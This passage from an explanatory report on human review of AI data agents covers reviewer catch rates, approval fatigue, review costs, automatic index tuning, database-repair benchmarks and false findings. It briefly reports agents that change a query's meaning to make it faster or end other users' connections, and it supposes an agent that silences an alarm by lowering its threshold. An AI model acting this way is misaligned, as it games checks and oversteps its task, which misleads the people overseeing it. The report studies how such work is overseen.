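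The paper also claims that agents can't push silent bugs into live data any more than humans can. The experiment doesn't test this, because mismatched packages make a pipeline crash rather than silently produce wrong data. A better test would plant a silent error, such as the faulty revenue join, and see whether the approval program rejects it.

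## When people review the work and what they catch

A company can test its human reviewers the same way it would test an approval program, by planting a faulty join and seeing whether they notice. In most such experiments, people have missed many of the errors, often while confident in their judgement. Review can still be worth paying for, because even a reviewer who misses many errors may catch an expensive one. Its value depends on what the reviewer can see, how often the agent is wrong, and what an uncaught error would cost.

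### What the reviewer needs to see

People can check an agent's work at several points, and they need different information at each.

| Form of review | In the churn study | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The agent asks before it deletes duplicate customers | The exact command, the number of rows it affects, and whether the company can undo it |
| Approving a plan | An analyst reads the steps before the agent starts | The chosen tables, the definition of a customer, and the planned comparisons |
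| Inspecting a finished result | An analyst reads the report before the managers do | The queries, the row counts after each join, the assumptions, and the source of every figure |
| Sampling results | An analyst rechecks 10 of the month's 200 reports | A random choice of reports, and the raw data to redo them |
| Stepping in on alerts | The agent works alone until a check fails or it asks a question | The cause of the alert, what the agent has already changed, and a way to stop it |

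Requiring a person to approve each action works well for deletions and outgoing messages, which are hard to reverse. It does little to catch a bad analysis, because the query that produced the incorrect 6% churn rate looks like any other join.

Reviewing a plan before the agent starts work is a good way to catch a wrong definition, such as counting free trials as customers. But an agent can follow a sound plan and still write a faulty join. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of research on oversight, experienced developers tend to treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

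A reviewer needs to be able to trace each number in a finished report to the query that produced it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined research papers written by AI agents and found that about four in five unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A churn report could make the same mistake by giving February's rate as March's. A reviewer who searched the agent's files for the number would find it and might miss the error.

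Even a well-documented result may be only one of several that the data allow. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing personas analysed the same four questions and reached opposite conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics read 40 of the analyses without knowing that agents had written them, and judged work on both sides to be free of major errors. A reviewer who saw only one of those analyses would have had little reason to object. An agent should therefore report the other reasonable choices it could have made, such as a different definition of churn, and whether they change the answer.

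Sampling lets most errors through because nobody looks at the other 190 reports, but it lets people learn how often the agent is wrong without much reviewing. Alerts take the least time, but they don't help with a silent error unless an automatic check or the agent itself detects a sign of trouble.

### Analysts checking AI-written analyses

For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts check work by ChatGPT's Code Interpreter. Most of the ten analyses contained a real error by the AI. When asked how many items bought in November were returned, for example, it added up the units instead of counting distinct products. When asked for the top five Nivea products, it overlooked everything under the brand name "Nivea Men".

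The analysts carried out 52 checks in total. They began 41 of them by reading the AI's explanation or code, and often turned to the data only after something looked wrong. An analyst who finds the AI's steps reasonable may therefore never check the data. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, then approved a wrong answer because it matched.

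The analysts noticed a possible problem in 34 of the 52 checks. Some of those suspicions concerned a correct analysis and others led nowhere, so this isn't a catch rate. The sessions allowed about 40 minutes for checking, or roughly 17 minutes per analysis. The analysts had also just seen the AI get a practice task wrong, so they were probably more alert than usual. The AI in this study is long out of date, but people may well still check work in a similar order.

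Checking an AI tool's work takes up time the tool is supposed to save. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 database questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Half used a commercial tool, running on GPT-4o, that wrote queries for them to check and edit, and the other half wrote their own. The tool's users finished each question 31% faster but got 46% right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points if one session in which the tool kept timing out is excluded.

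The two groups produced similar numbers of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 without. Those figures imply that the tool's users also produced more than five wrong answers an hour, compared with two or three for the other group. Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran without trouble, and participants' positive remarks while working didn't reliably predict whether their answers were right. The questions came from BIRD, whose answer key has many known errors, so both groups may have done somewhat better than their scores indicate.

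Many people who receive a data agent's reports can't read SQL. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed eight analyses of a television maker's sales to ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. The participants saw a plain-language account of each analysis, produced by Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model. Virk and Liu warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered those who found the most a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

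The group didn't catch any flaw consistently, and everyone missed some of the serious ones. Several took no technical knowledge to spot. For example, most participants didn't object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, which any marketer would normally think of. They were better at spotting visible mistakes than omissions.

The layout of the analysis made some difference to how many people noticed flaws. In one task, the AI had to estimate sales at prices from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey with new participants, eight of nine noticed when the analysis appeared as separate steps. Only four of nine noticed when each step also listed two alternative methods, perhaps because the technical options confused them. On half of the eight tasks, though, people who saw the alternatives found the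 most flaws. With nine people per version, these results are suggestive at best.

The most recent of these experiments, from November 2026, tested repair as well as detection. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people complex queries with planted errors and up to 20 minutes for each. Half of the participants had less than a year's experience with SQL. All 16 knew that each query was wrong, which a reviewer normally doesn't know.

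When participants could use ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, they finished 32 of 43 attempts to repair a query, but 9 of the 32 repairs they considered finished were wrong. Without it, they finished 5 of 16 attempts, and only one repair was correct. They spent a median of 5.5 minutes working out what the query did but only 1.3 minutes verifying a repair.

GPT-5.4 did better alone than with the participants, getting 90–100% of the same debugging tasks right when Sullivan and colleagues gave it the tasks directly. This was partly because participants often left out information. Of 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, 33 included neither the task's requirements nor the schema. Some of this was deliberate, especially among undergraduates. They asked for hints because they wanted to solve the problem themselves, which is a good way to learn SQL but a poor way to check a company's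 revenue.

A model may therefore review a query better than a person does when someone has written down the query's purpose. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers of time-series analyses found faults that the human reviewers hadn't raised, including data loaded in reverse order and a 365-day calendar for a market that trades about 252 days a year. But the AI reviewers' comments overlapped little with the human reviewers' comments, so they were a poor substitute for human review. At the subscription company, a model could look for duplicated rows while the analyst considers whether finance would count a paused subscription as a cancellation.

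Errors that arise in real work are harder to study, because nobody has a complete list of them. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reviewed the records of three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents working under the lead agent. The lead agent made the most errors but also caught many, including some of the human's, such as a wrong data folder. A low share isn't necessarily a failure, since the human can't catch an error that another agent has already fixed. The counts also exclude errors that everyone missed.

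None of these studies used Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Newer agents probably make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder for reviewers to see.

### Trusting work that looks right

The analysts and marketers in these studies looked for mistakes because researchers asked them to. In everyday work, people may not look very hard, especially if the agent has been right many times before. Most of the evidence on such over-reliance comes from outside data work.

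In *Looks Fine to Me*, a programming experiment from October 2026, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people supervise a coding agent. Sometimes its code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily dealt with the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and stayed confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

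The reviewers were busy the whole time, so counting their clicks would have made them look careful. An analyst could spend ten minutes on the churn report, open every chart and correct the spelling without comparing the 600 rows with the 300 customers who left.

Better displays have improved reviewers' speed more than their accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses websites (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In the first, the agent calculated how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the answer was still wrong after human review in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

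People found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. They often defended a wrong answer by pointing out that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Gu's analysts risked the same mistake when they judged the steps before the data.

Seeing the AI's answer first may be part of the problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions with or without seeing the model's two most likely answers. Seeing them raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy didn't clearly improve, and people adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not. People who worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answer didn't show this pattern, but their accuracy didn't clearly rise either. A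 churn reviewer could similarly get a rough figure from the customer lists before opening the agent's report.

The largest experiment tested how people review single commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

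The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than someone whose own database was at risk. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain a drop from 17% to 5%. An analyst asked to approve hundreds of harmless queries is probably less likely to notice the one that deletes a table.

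### Supervision in daily use

Field data on supervision also come mostly from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool use on Anthropic's public API, and business intelligence for a few percent at most.

People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching for trouble. The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

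People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that asks at the right time saves its supervisor from watching constantly, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

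People supervised complex tasks less than simple ones. On the public interface, they had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. People understandably don't want to approve every step of a long job, but mistakes are more likely and harder to trace in complex work. Anthropic used Claude to classify these interactions, and couldn't see any review that took place later in customers' own systems.

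By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Some may have changed their minds rather than found an error, but the gap between 3% and 39% suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of commands.

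Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. These rates don't apply to ordinary use. Users also chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

People may intervene less often because the agent has improved or because they are checking its work less carefully. Suppose the subscription company's agent writes 100 reports a month, five of them wrong, and a careful analyst catches three. Six months later the analyst catches only one. The agent may have improved, so that fewer than two reports a month are wrong. Or it may still get five wrong, and the analyst has started to skim. In that case, four wrong reports reach the managers each month instead of two, even though the company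 has recorded fewer errors.

To tell these cases apart, the company needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the same analyst. Anthropic had such a measure for its own staff. Between August and December 2025, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the fall in interventions reassuring, because the fall alone would have fitted either explanation.

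### When review pays

Review is worth its cost if

C < p × c × L

where C is the cost of reviewing one result, p is the probability that the result is wrong when it reaches the reviewer, c is the share of wrong results that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss that catching one prevents. If 5% of reports are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of those, and each would have cost $2,000, review is worth up to $60 per report. If the loss is only $500, it is worth up to $15.

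An analyst who costs the company $90 an hour and takes 17 minutes, as in Gu's study, costs about $25 per report. That is a good use of money in the first case and a waste in the second. With the catch rate held at 60%, the most that review is worth varies enormously:

| Share of reports that are wrong | Loss of $500 | Loss of $2,000 | Loss of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3 | $12 | $120 |
| 5% | $15 | $60 | $600 |
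| 10% | $30 | $120 | $1,200 |

Review is worth less when errors cause smaller losses, for example because they are easy to roll back, or when automatic checks catch them earlier. The reviewer's false alarms also add to the cost of review. If an analyst wrongly sends back 4% of the correct reports and each takes $100 to redo, that adds about $4 per report.

Even a poor reviewer can be worth having when the possible loss is large. Suppose one command in 10,000 would cause $50,000 of damage. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of such commands, as Anthropic's testers did, saves an average of 68 cents per command reviewed. At $90 an hour, that pays for about 27 seconds of review, which is longer than it takes to read one command.

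Human review is worth less if an automatic check already screens the commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Adding a person after the check would be worth about 3 cents per command, enough to pay for roughly one second of attention.

The hardest number to get is usually p. If the subscription company believes that between 1% and 10% of its reports are wrong, each error costs $2,000, and review catches 60% of errors, then reviewing a report is worth between $12 and $120. At a cost of $25, review breaks even when p is about 2.1%, so the company only has to find out whether p is above or below that.

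The log of corrections includes only the errors that reviewers catch, so it measures p × c rather than p. If a reviewer makes three corrections in 100 reports but catches only 60% of errors, the true error rate is 5%. A company that used 3% instead would undervalue review by $24 a report.

A sampled audit gives a better estimate. The company picks reports at random, and someone redoes each one from the raw data, preferably before seeing the agent's answer. If 6 of 200 reports are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. The estimate is above the break-even point of 2.1%, which favors review, but the interval includes 2.1%, so the true rate could still be too low to justify it.

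People tend to overestimate what a clean audit proves. If n randomly chosen results contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 60 clean reports are compatible with an error rate of 5%, and the company would need about 144 clean reports to be fairly sure the rate was below 2.1%.

Auditors also miss errors, and a company can estimate how many by planting errors in copies of real reports. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested expert reviewers in a similar way, by putting 36 errors into a research paper written by an agent. If auditors find 80% of the planted errors, an observed error rate of 3% implies a true rate of about 3.75%. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the natural ones, so they should include wrong definitions as well as duplicated rows.

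Error rates can also differ between kinds of report, which an average doesn't show. Suppose 150 of the 200 audited reports were routine monthly counts, with one error among them, and the other 50 answered new questions, with five errors. The estimated error rates are 0.7% and 10%, which makes review worth about $8 for a routine count and $120 for a new question. It then makes sense to review every answer to a new question but only a sample of the routine counts. These estimates are rough because there are so few errors, and the sampling has to continue because a new model or a changed table can alter the error rates without anyone noticing. Rechecking one routine report in 20 costs only about $1.25 per report produced.

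### Reading every line

Joseph Machado, who has about ten years' experience building data pipelines, still reads every line of code an AI writes for him. He told MotherDuck that if an engineer just lets an agent carry on, two prompts later there can be 30 different files and "You have no idea what's happening." He also said he needs to know the data model to help colleagues use data well, because understanding it means understanding how the business works.

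Reading the code lets Machado catch errors and also keeps him able to repair the pipeline when something breaks. The rule above leaves out this second benefit. His argument is weaker for code that nobody will run again.

Jordan Tigani claims that agents can run the traditional work of a data team, but he keeps people responsible for checking the answers. He reports that MotherDuck's lead data engineer, Nick Ursa, has no backlog for the first time in his career. Ursa used to make sure that his own numbers were right, and now he makes sure that the agent's are. Tigani writes that the answers still have to be right and that a person has to decide how much quality control to do, so he and Machado disagree mostly about how much to read.

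Tigani's best argument is about delay. He describes a marketing manager who notices a rise in churn and files a request, which passes from an analyst to a data engineer and back. By the time the dashboard is ready, churn has recovered and the manager has forgotten why the question mattered. Seventeen minutes of an analyst's time for review may cost $25, but the business could lose much more if the report waits three days for that review.

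Neither Tigani nor Machado gives an error rate, and both have a commercial interest, since Tigani's company sells a data platform for agents to work on and Machado sells courses in data engineering. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, takes a position between theirs, though he is writing about software in general. Two years earlier he had advised programmers to review every line of generated code. He now thinks every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but other agents can do much of the reading.

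The same rule justifies different amounts of review for the two kinds of work these men describe. Suppose a mistake in the subscription company's core revenue table costs $100 a night and goes unnoticed for 60 nights, for a total loss of $6,000. If there is a 5% chance of an error and a 60% chance that review catches it, reviewing the change is worth $180, or two hours of an analyst's time, which is enough to read a moderate amount of code line by line. For a one-off question about last week's churn, where a wrong answer might cost $500, the same rates justify ten minutes of review.

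## Finding and fixing problems without being asked

All the work described so far began with a person's request. Someone who requests a churn report has already noticed that customers are leaving and decided that the reason is worth knowing. An agent that chooses its own tasks, as L4 requires on the scale Zhu and colleagues propose, has to do both itself. It must then find the cause, act on it and confirm that the action helped. Because no one is waiting for the result, people are unlikely to notice if it looks wrong.

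### One failed load

Suppose the subscription company's nightly load normally copies about 330 payments into the data warehouse. On Tuesday it copies only 220 and finishes without an error message.

The agent notices because a rule flags any night with fewer than 240 payments. The same rule would miss a load that lost 60 payments and raise a false alarm on a holiday with few payments. If the company monitors 100 tables and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm every night, it gets about 365 false alarms a year. If there are also 20 real faults and the rules catch 18, fewer than 5% of the alarms are real. An analyst would soon ignore the alarms, but an agent with permission to act might "repair" correct tables hundreds of times a year.

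Next the agent has to judge whether the problem matters. At $20 each, the 110 missing payments come to $2,200. The fix can wait if the table only feeds a monthly chart. But if another program uses it to suspend unpaid accounts at 8 a.m., 110 customers who have paid will lose access. The payments table doesn't show which programs use it, so the agent needs a separate record of them.

Fewer people may have paid, or the load may have lost some payments. The billing system's own count is 330, which rules out the first explanation, and the load's log shows that the export of European payments timed out. An agent that stopped there would probably rerun the export and get the same alarm on Wednesday. If it kept looking, it might find that a new report was keeping the billing database busy at the same hour.

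To repair the table, the agent loads the European payments without adding the other 220 again. Preventing the next failure means moving the report to another time, but the billing team owns the report, so the agent should probably message that team instead of changing the schedule.

Finally, the agent checks that the number and total value of payments match the billing system, and that Wednesday's load also finishes. It isn't enough for the alarm to stop, because lowering the limit from 240 to 200 would stop it without fixing the problem.

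### Automatic indexing

Microsoft's cloud database service, Azure SQL Database, has offered automatic tuning since January 2016. The tuning software finds and fixes one narrow kind of problem without review, and much of its work consists of adding and removing indexes.

An index is a structure that speeds up queries. With an index on customer number, a database can go straight to one customer's payments instead of reading millions of rows. But an index takes up storage, and the database has to update it whenever the table changes, so a badly chosen one can slow the database down.

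The service uses the database's records of queries that could have used a missing index, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2021). Index-tuning software usually then uses the query optimizer, the part of a database that decides how to run each query, to estimate how much work the query would take if the index existed.

These estimates are often wrong. *AI Meets AI* (Ding, Das and colleagues, 2019) compared pairs of plans for the same query where the optimizer had predicted that one would need less work. In about 20–30% of the pairs, that plan used more processor time. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the serious slowdowns to the optimizer underestimating how many rows from one table it had to match. Because of that underestimate, it chooses to search for matches one row at a time using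 the new index, which works well for ten rows, but there may be a million.

The service therefore measures the index's effect. According to Microsoft's documentation, it builds the index when the database is quiet and compares the queries' performance before and after. This takes 30 minutes to 72 hours, depending on how often the queries run. The service removes the index immediately if performance falls, and also removes it if it brings no significant improvement.

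*Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) describes a service that generated index recommendations for every database on the platform and implemented them automatically for a large fraction. Das and colleagues reported that it had significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases. But Wu and colleagues cite their finding that the service had to revert around 11% of the indexes it created because queries had slowed down.

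The service can reverse a harmful change without diagnosing the cause. Virtual-DBA, a database services firm, investigated an index that the service had created and then removed. The index had slowed the insertion of large batches of new rows, and the affected queries used 108% more resources. Microsoft's reports didn't identify those queries, so people had to search for the cause after the service had already fixed the problem.

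Microsoft also restricts what the service can do. The service never drops an index that enforces uniqueness, such as one that prevents two customers from having the same number, and it doesn't recommend new indexes for tables larger than 10 gigabytes. Microsoft turned index creation and removal off by default for new servers (*New Azure SQL Database automatic tuning default settings*, 2020), and both are still off by default in Azure SQL Database, although index creation is on by default in the version for Fabric, Microsoft's data platform. A cautious administrator who reads a recommendation and runs the SQL by hand can end up with less protection, because the service then neither measures the effect nor reverts the change.

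Oracle's database uses a different procedure, described in *Automatic Indexing in Oracle* (Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues, 2025). A new index stays hidden from users' queries while a background task tests it on recent ones. If a query improves enough, the index becomes visible. If another query later gets slower, Oracle returns only that query to its old plan, so the others keep the benefit. The company reports a 15% performance improvement on a customer's workload. *AIM* (Yadav, Valluri and Zaït, 2026) describes an index manager at Meta that was validated on thousands of databases and has a "no regression" guarantee. Both descriptions come from people who built the systems, but the three companies agree that an index should be judged by its effect on real queries.

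### Why indexing could do without review

Azure's service could run without review even though it got about one index in nine wrong. Its goal is a number that the database already measures, and the same queries run repeatedly, so the service can soon make a fair comparison of performance before and after a change. An ordinary index changes a query's speed but not its answer, so a bad one can't put a wrong figure in a report. Dropping it reverses the effects, except for the time people spent waiting. The procedure doesn't require a language model because it doesn't depend on what a payment or a customer is.

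Other data work has fewer of these properties:

| Task | How to tell whether it worked | How long that takes | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an index | The same queries use fewer resources | 30 minutes to three days | Yes, by dropping it |
| Reload missing payments | The count and total match the billing system | Minutes | Usually, from the previous version |
| Redefine "active customer" | Finance and the product team agree that it suits their purpose | Until they have discussed it | The definition, but not decisions based on it |
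| Explain a fall in sales | A controlled experiment, if one is possible | Weeks or months | The explanation, but not money spent because of it |

Reloading payments is fairly close to indexing, so it is a good candidate for repair without human review. Redefining a metric is very different because no measurement can show that the change was an improvement. If an agent replaces finance's definition of an active customer with the product team's, March's count falls from 9,700 to 9,000, but both numbers are correct under their own definitions.

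A fall in sales has a cause, but one month's figures may not reveal it. Suppose sales fall from $20,000 to $17,000, and an agent blames a new sign-up page and restores the old one. The next month's sales are $19,000. The change of page may not be why sales rose, because a better month often follows an unusually bad one whatever anybody does. An agent that investigates only bad months will therefore seem to fix many of them. The company could test the effect of the sign-up page by showing each version to a random half of its visitors, but it can't run such a test for every possible cause, such as a competitor's sale or a wet spring.

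Language models can also propose indexes. *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5's recommendations, generated five times per query, with those of Microsoft's conventional tuning tool. GPT-5's best attempt was comparable to the tool's for about 67% of queries, and it made 31% of queries at least 20% faster than the tool did. But its recommendations varied a lot between attempts, and the worst caused severe slowdowns. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, advise against using the recommendations directly. A newer model may well be more consistent.

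One remedy is to measure each recommendation before keeping it, as Azure does. But building an index and running the queries takes time and can disrupt other work, and the burden grows with the number of bad ideas a model produces. Wang and colleagues found a less demanding way to use GPT-5. They identified recurring patterns in its choices and wrote them into a simple program, which provided most of the benefit and gave the same answer every time.

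### Diagnosing faulty databases

A query can be slow for reasons other than indexes, such as an unfinished transaction blocking it or a database with too little memory. Language models are more useful for diagnosing these problems, because the evidence is scattered across logs, settings and manuals.

D-Bot, an early system of this kind, assigns possible causes to several specialised agents, which search for evidence and review each other's findings. *GaussMaster* (2025) extends this approach to the GaussDB database, with a chief agent that directs specialists in areas such as resource use. *Data Agent* (2025) claims that a similar system significantly outperforms traditional methods and GPT-4 on faults it hasn't seen. But a good diagnosis doesn't necessarily lead to a good repair, and the newest test measures both.

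*DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) gave agents 454 faulty databases to repair. Each agent received a user complaint and the queries that had slowed down or failed. It could inspect and change the live database before submitting a report and a repair script. The researchers then applied the script to a fresh copy of the database and reran the queries.

If r is the time the queries take after the repair divided by the time they took before the fault, a repair that leaves them no faster than normal scores

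R = 80 − 10(r − 1), for 1 ≤ r < 8

The repair score, R, is 80 if queries return to normal speed and can reach 100 if they run faster than normal. It is zero if the queries fail, take at least eight times as long as normal, or no longer request the same data. A language model gives the diagnostic report a score, D, out of 100, and the total is 0.7R + 0.3D. An agent that restored normal speed and wrote a perfect report would get 86.

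| Harness | Model | PostgreSQL | MySQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | GPT-6 Astra | 56.81 | 55.61 |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 53.62 | 51.22 |
| ReAct | Qwen3.8 Max | 43.64 | 46.31 |
| ReAct | Kimi K3 | 39.40 | 46.01 |
| DBAIOps | GPT-6 Astra | 23.27 | 11.03 |
| D-Bot | GPT-6 Astra | 20.09 | Not supported |

The marking is lenient towards partial repairs. An agent that always wrote a perfect report but left the queries four times slower than normal would score 65, more than any agent achieved. But the cases are unusually hard. Zhao and colleagues chose the candidates on which an agent using the older o3 model did worst, then had a database administrator with five years' experience review them. Agents would probably score higher on everyday faults. The test didn't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

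D-Bot and DBAIOps did badly even though they ran on the same model as the two best agents. The two systems were designed mainly to write reports, so Zhao and colleagues had a separate language model turn each report into a repair script. Neither system could try a repair and see what happened. This makes the comparison a little unfair to them, but the results suggest that a company wanting repairs should prefer an agent that can test its own fixes.

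Even agents that could test their fixes often stopped too soon. Zhao and colleagues found that in over half the cases where GPT-6 Astra failed or left the queries more than 20% slower than normal, the queries worked again but were still slow. This was true with either harness. Some agents also rewrote a slow query into one with a different meaning. In the payments example, an agent might speed up a revenue report by leaving out Europe.

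In one case, an unfinished transaction and a stream of large updates were slowing down a film database. GPT-6 Astra found the updates and ended the connections that were sending them, but new connections took their place. It spent four rounds on this without tracing the updates to their source. An agent that reruns the European export every night likewise treats the symptom instead of the cause. A human administrator who commented on the database case also objected that ending active connections could interrupt somebody's work, and would have coordinated with the people responsible for that work.

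Every DiagDBench case contains a real fault that a user has already reported. The score therefore doesn't measure whether an agent would notice an unreported fault, or whether it would leave a healthy database alone.

### Repairing pipelines

Tests of pipeline repair also don't require agents to decide whether anything is wrong. Snowflake's data-engineering benchmark includes some broken tables, but each task tells the agent what to work on, and the published success rates don't separate repairing from building. Tagliabue and Greco's agents repaired a pipeline that the researchers had deliberately broken.

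Related work suggests that a company should use fixed rules to flag problems and let the agent investigate them. Hex's models were good at tracing an odd trend to its cause but rarely questioned a suspicious number unprompted, and Stancil found that agents had more trouble with faults in data than in code.

Before allowing unreviewed repairs, the company could replay old nights on a copy of the warehouse. Suppose it replays 100 normal nights and 20 with known faults, and the agent repairs 16 of the faults but changes correct data on ten of the normal nights. Its repair rate is 80% and its false repair rate is 10%. If real faults occur on only one night in 50, the agent would make about six good repairs a year and change correct data on about 36 nights, so the repair rate alone would be a misleading measure of its usefulness.

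### Chance findings

An agent can also look for interesting patterns rather than faults. It might compare churn by price plan, country, phone model, sign-up day and dozens of other characteristics, then report any unusual result as an "insight". The more comparisons it makes, the more patterns it will find by chance.

Analysts usually judge a difference by its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real one. They often call a result significant if this is below 5%. Suppose an agent tests 100 characteristics that have nothing to do with churn, and the tests are independent. About five will look significant anyway. The probability of at least one false finding is

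1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Even if ten of the 100 characteristics do affect churn and the test detects eight of them, the other 90 still produce between four and five false findings. More than a third of the agent's findings are then wrong, even though every calculation is correct.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a p-value must be 0.0005 or lower. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5% or less, but it misses many real patterns. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses slightly fewer, because it relaxes the threshold after each finding.

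The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts some false findings but limits their expected share. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ (k/m) × q

where q is the share of false findings the company will tolerate. The agent then reports the k patterns with the smallest p-values. Suppose the five smallest of 100 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0019 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the agent reports five patterns. Bonferroni leaves two, and Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 5% leaves four. The standard guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of related ones.

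Bonferroni suits a search where a single false finding would be expensive, for example because the agent can change prices by itself. Benjamini–Hochberg makes more sense when the agent only suggests ideas that an analyst will follow up.

All of these corrections need an accurate count of the tests. If an agent looks at 100 charts and calculates a p-value only for the most striking one, it has in effect made 100 comparisons. The harness can log every query, but counting queries can understate the number of comparisons, because one query that breaks churn down by 50 countries contains many. A search that runs every night adds more comparisons, and at five chance findings a night it would produce about 1,800 a year.

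Another approach is to let the agent search for patterns in half of the customers' data and test its findings on the other half. If it finds five chance patterns in the first half, each has a 5% chance of passing the second test, so an average of 0.25 false findings survive. The company should use permissions rather than an instruction to keep the agent from seeing the second half while it searches.

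Statistical corrections only address false findings that arise by chance. If the European payments are missing from the data, the apparent fall in European sales will be highly significant and will pass every test above. An agent should check that the data are complete before looking for insights.

Benchmarks such as DAB and DataSpace give an agent one question at a time, so they can't show whether it would correct for the number of comparisons it chooses to make. A company can easily test this by randomly shuffling which customers are marked as having left. Shuffling breaks any real link between churn and the other columns, so any churn pattern in the shuffled data is due to chance. An agent that applies a 5% correction properly should report a pattern in no more than about one in 20 shuffled copies. If it reports one in nearly all of them, its findings about the real customers can't be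 trusted much either.

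## Who is responsible for an unreviewed result

A false churn pattern wastes a company's time, but some data work determines what happens to a person. Suppose a credit agency uses a data agent to calculate the credit scores it sells to banks. To count each person's missed payments, the agent should use a table of unpaid bills, but it picks a table of payment attempts, which has a row for every time a company tried to charge a card.

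Clara's card expired in May. Her phone company tried to charge it three times before she paid the bill with a new card the same day. The agent counted the failed charges as three missed payments, although she had missed none, and her score fell from 640 to 560. Her bank refused every application with a score below 600, including hers. The query ran without an error message, and nobody reviewed the score.

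Any of four parties could have prevented this. The vendor that sold the agent could have warned that it confuses similar tables. The agency's data team could have described the tables more clearly or blocked access to the wrong one. The agency's managers could have required a check before releasing the scores. The bank could have given Clara a way to dispute her score before it refused her.

The law divides responsibility less evenly. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A controller must keep the data accurate and be able to show that it complies. The agency and the bank are both controllers. A data engineer who wrote a misleading table description answers to the agency, and the agency answers to Clara and the regulator. The agency may be able to recover its losses from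 the vendor, but their contract doesn't remove the agency's duties to Clara.

### What an investigator would need

An investigator has to find out what happened that night, possibly long afterwards. Each record answers a different question:

| Record | What it could reveal in Clara's case |
|---|---|
| The request | Whether someone asked for missed payments or failed charges |
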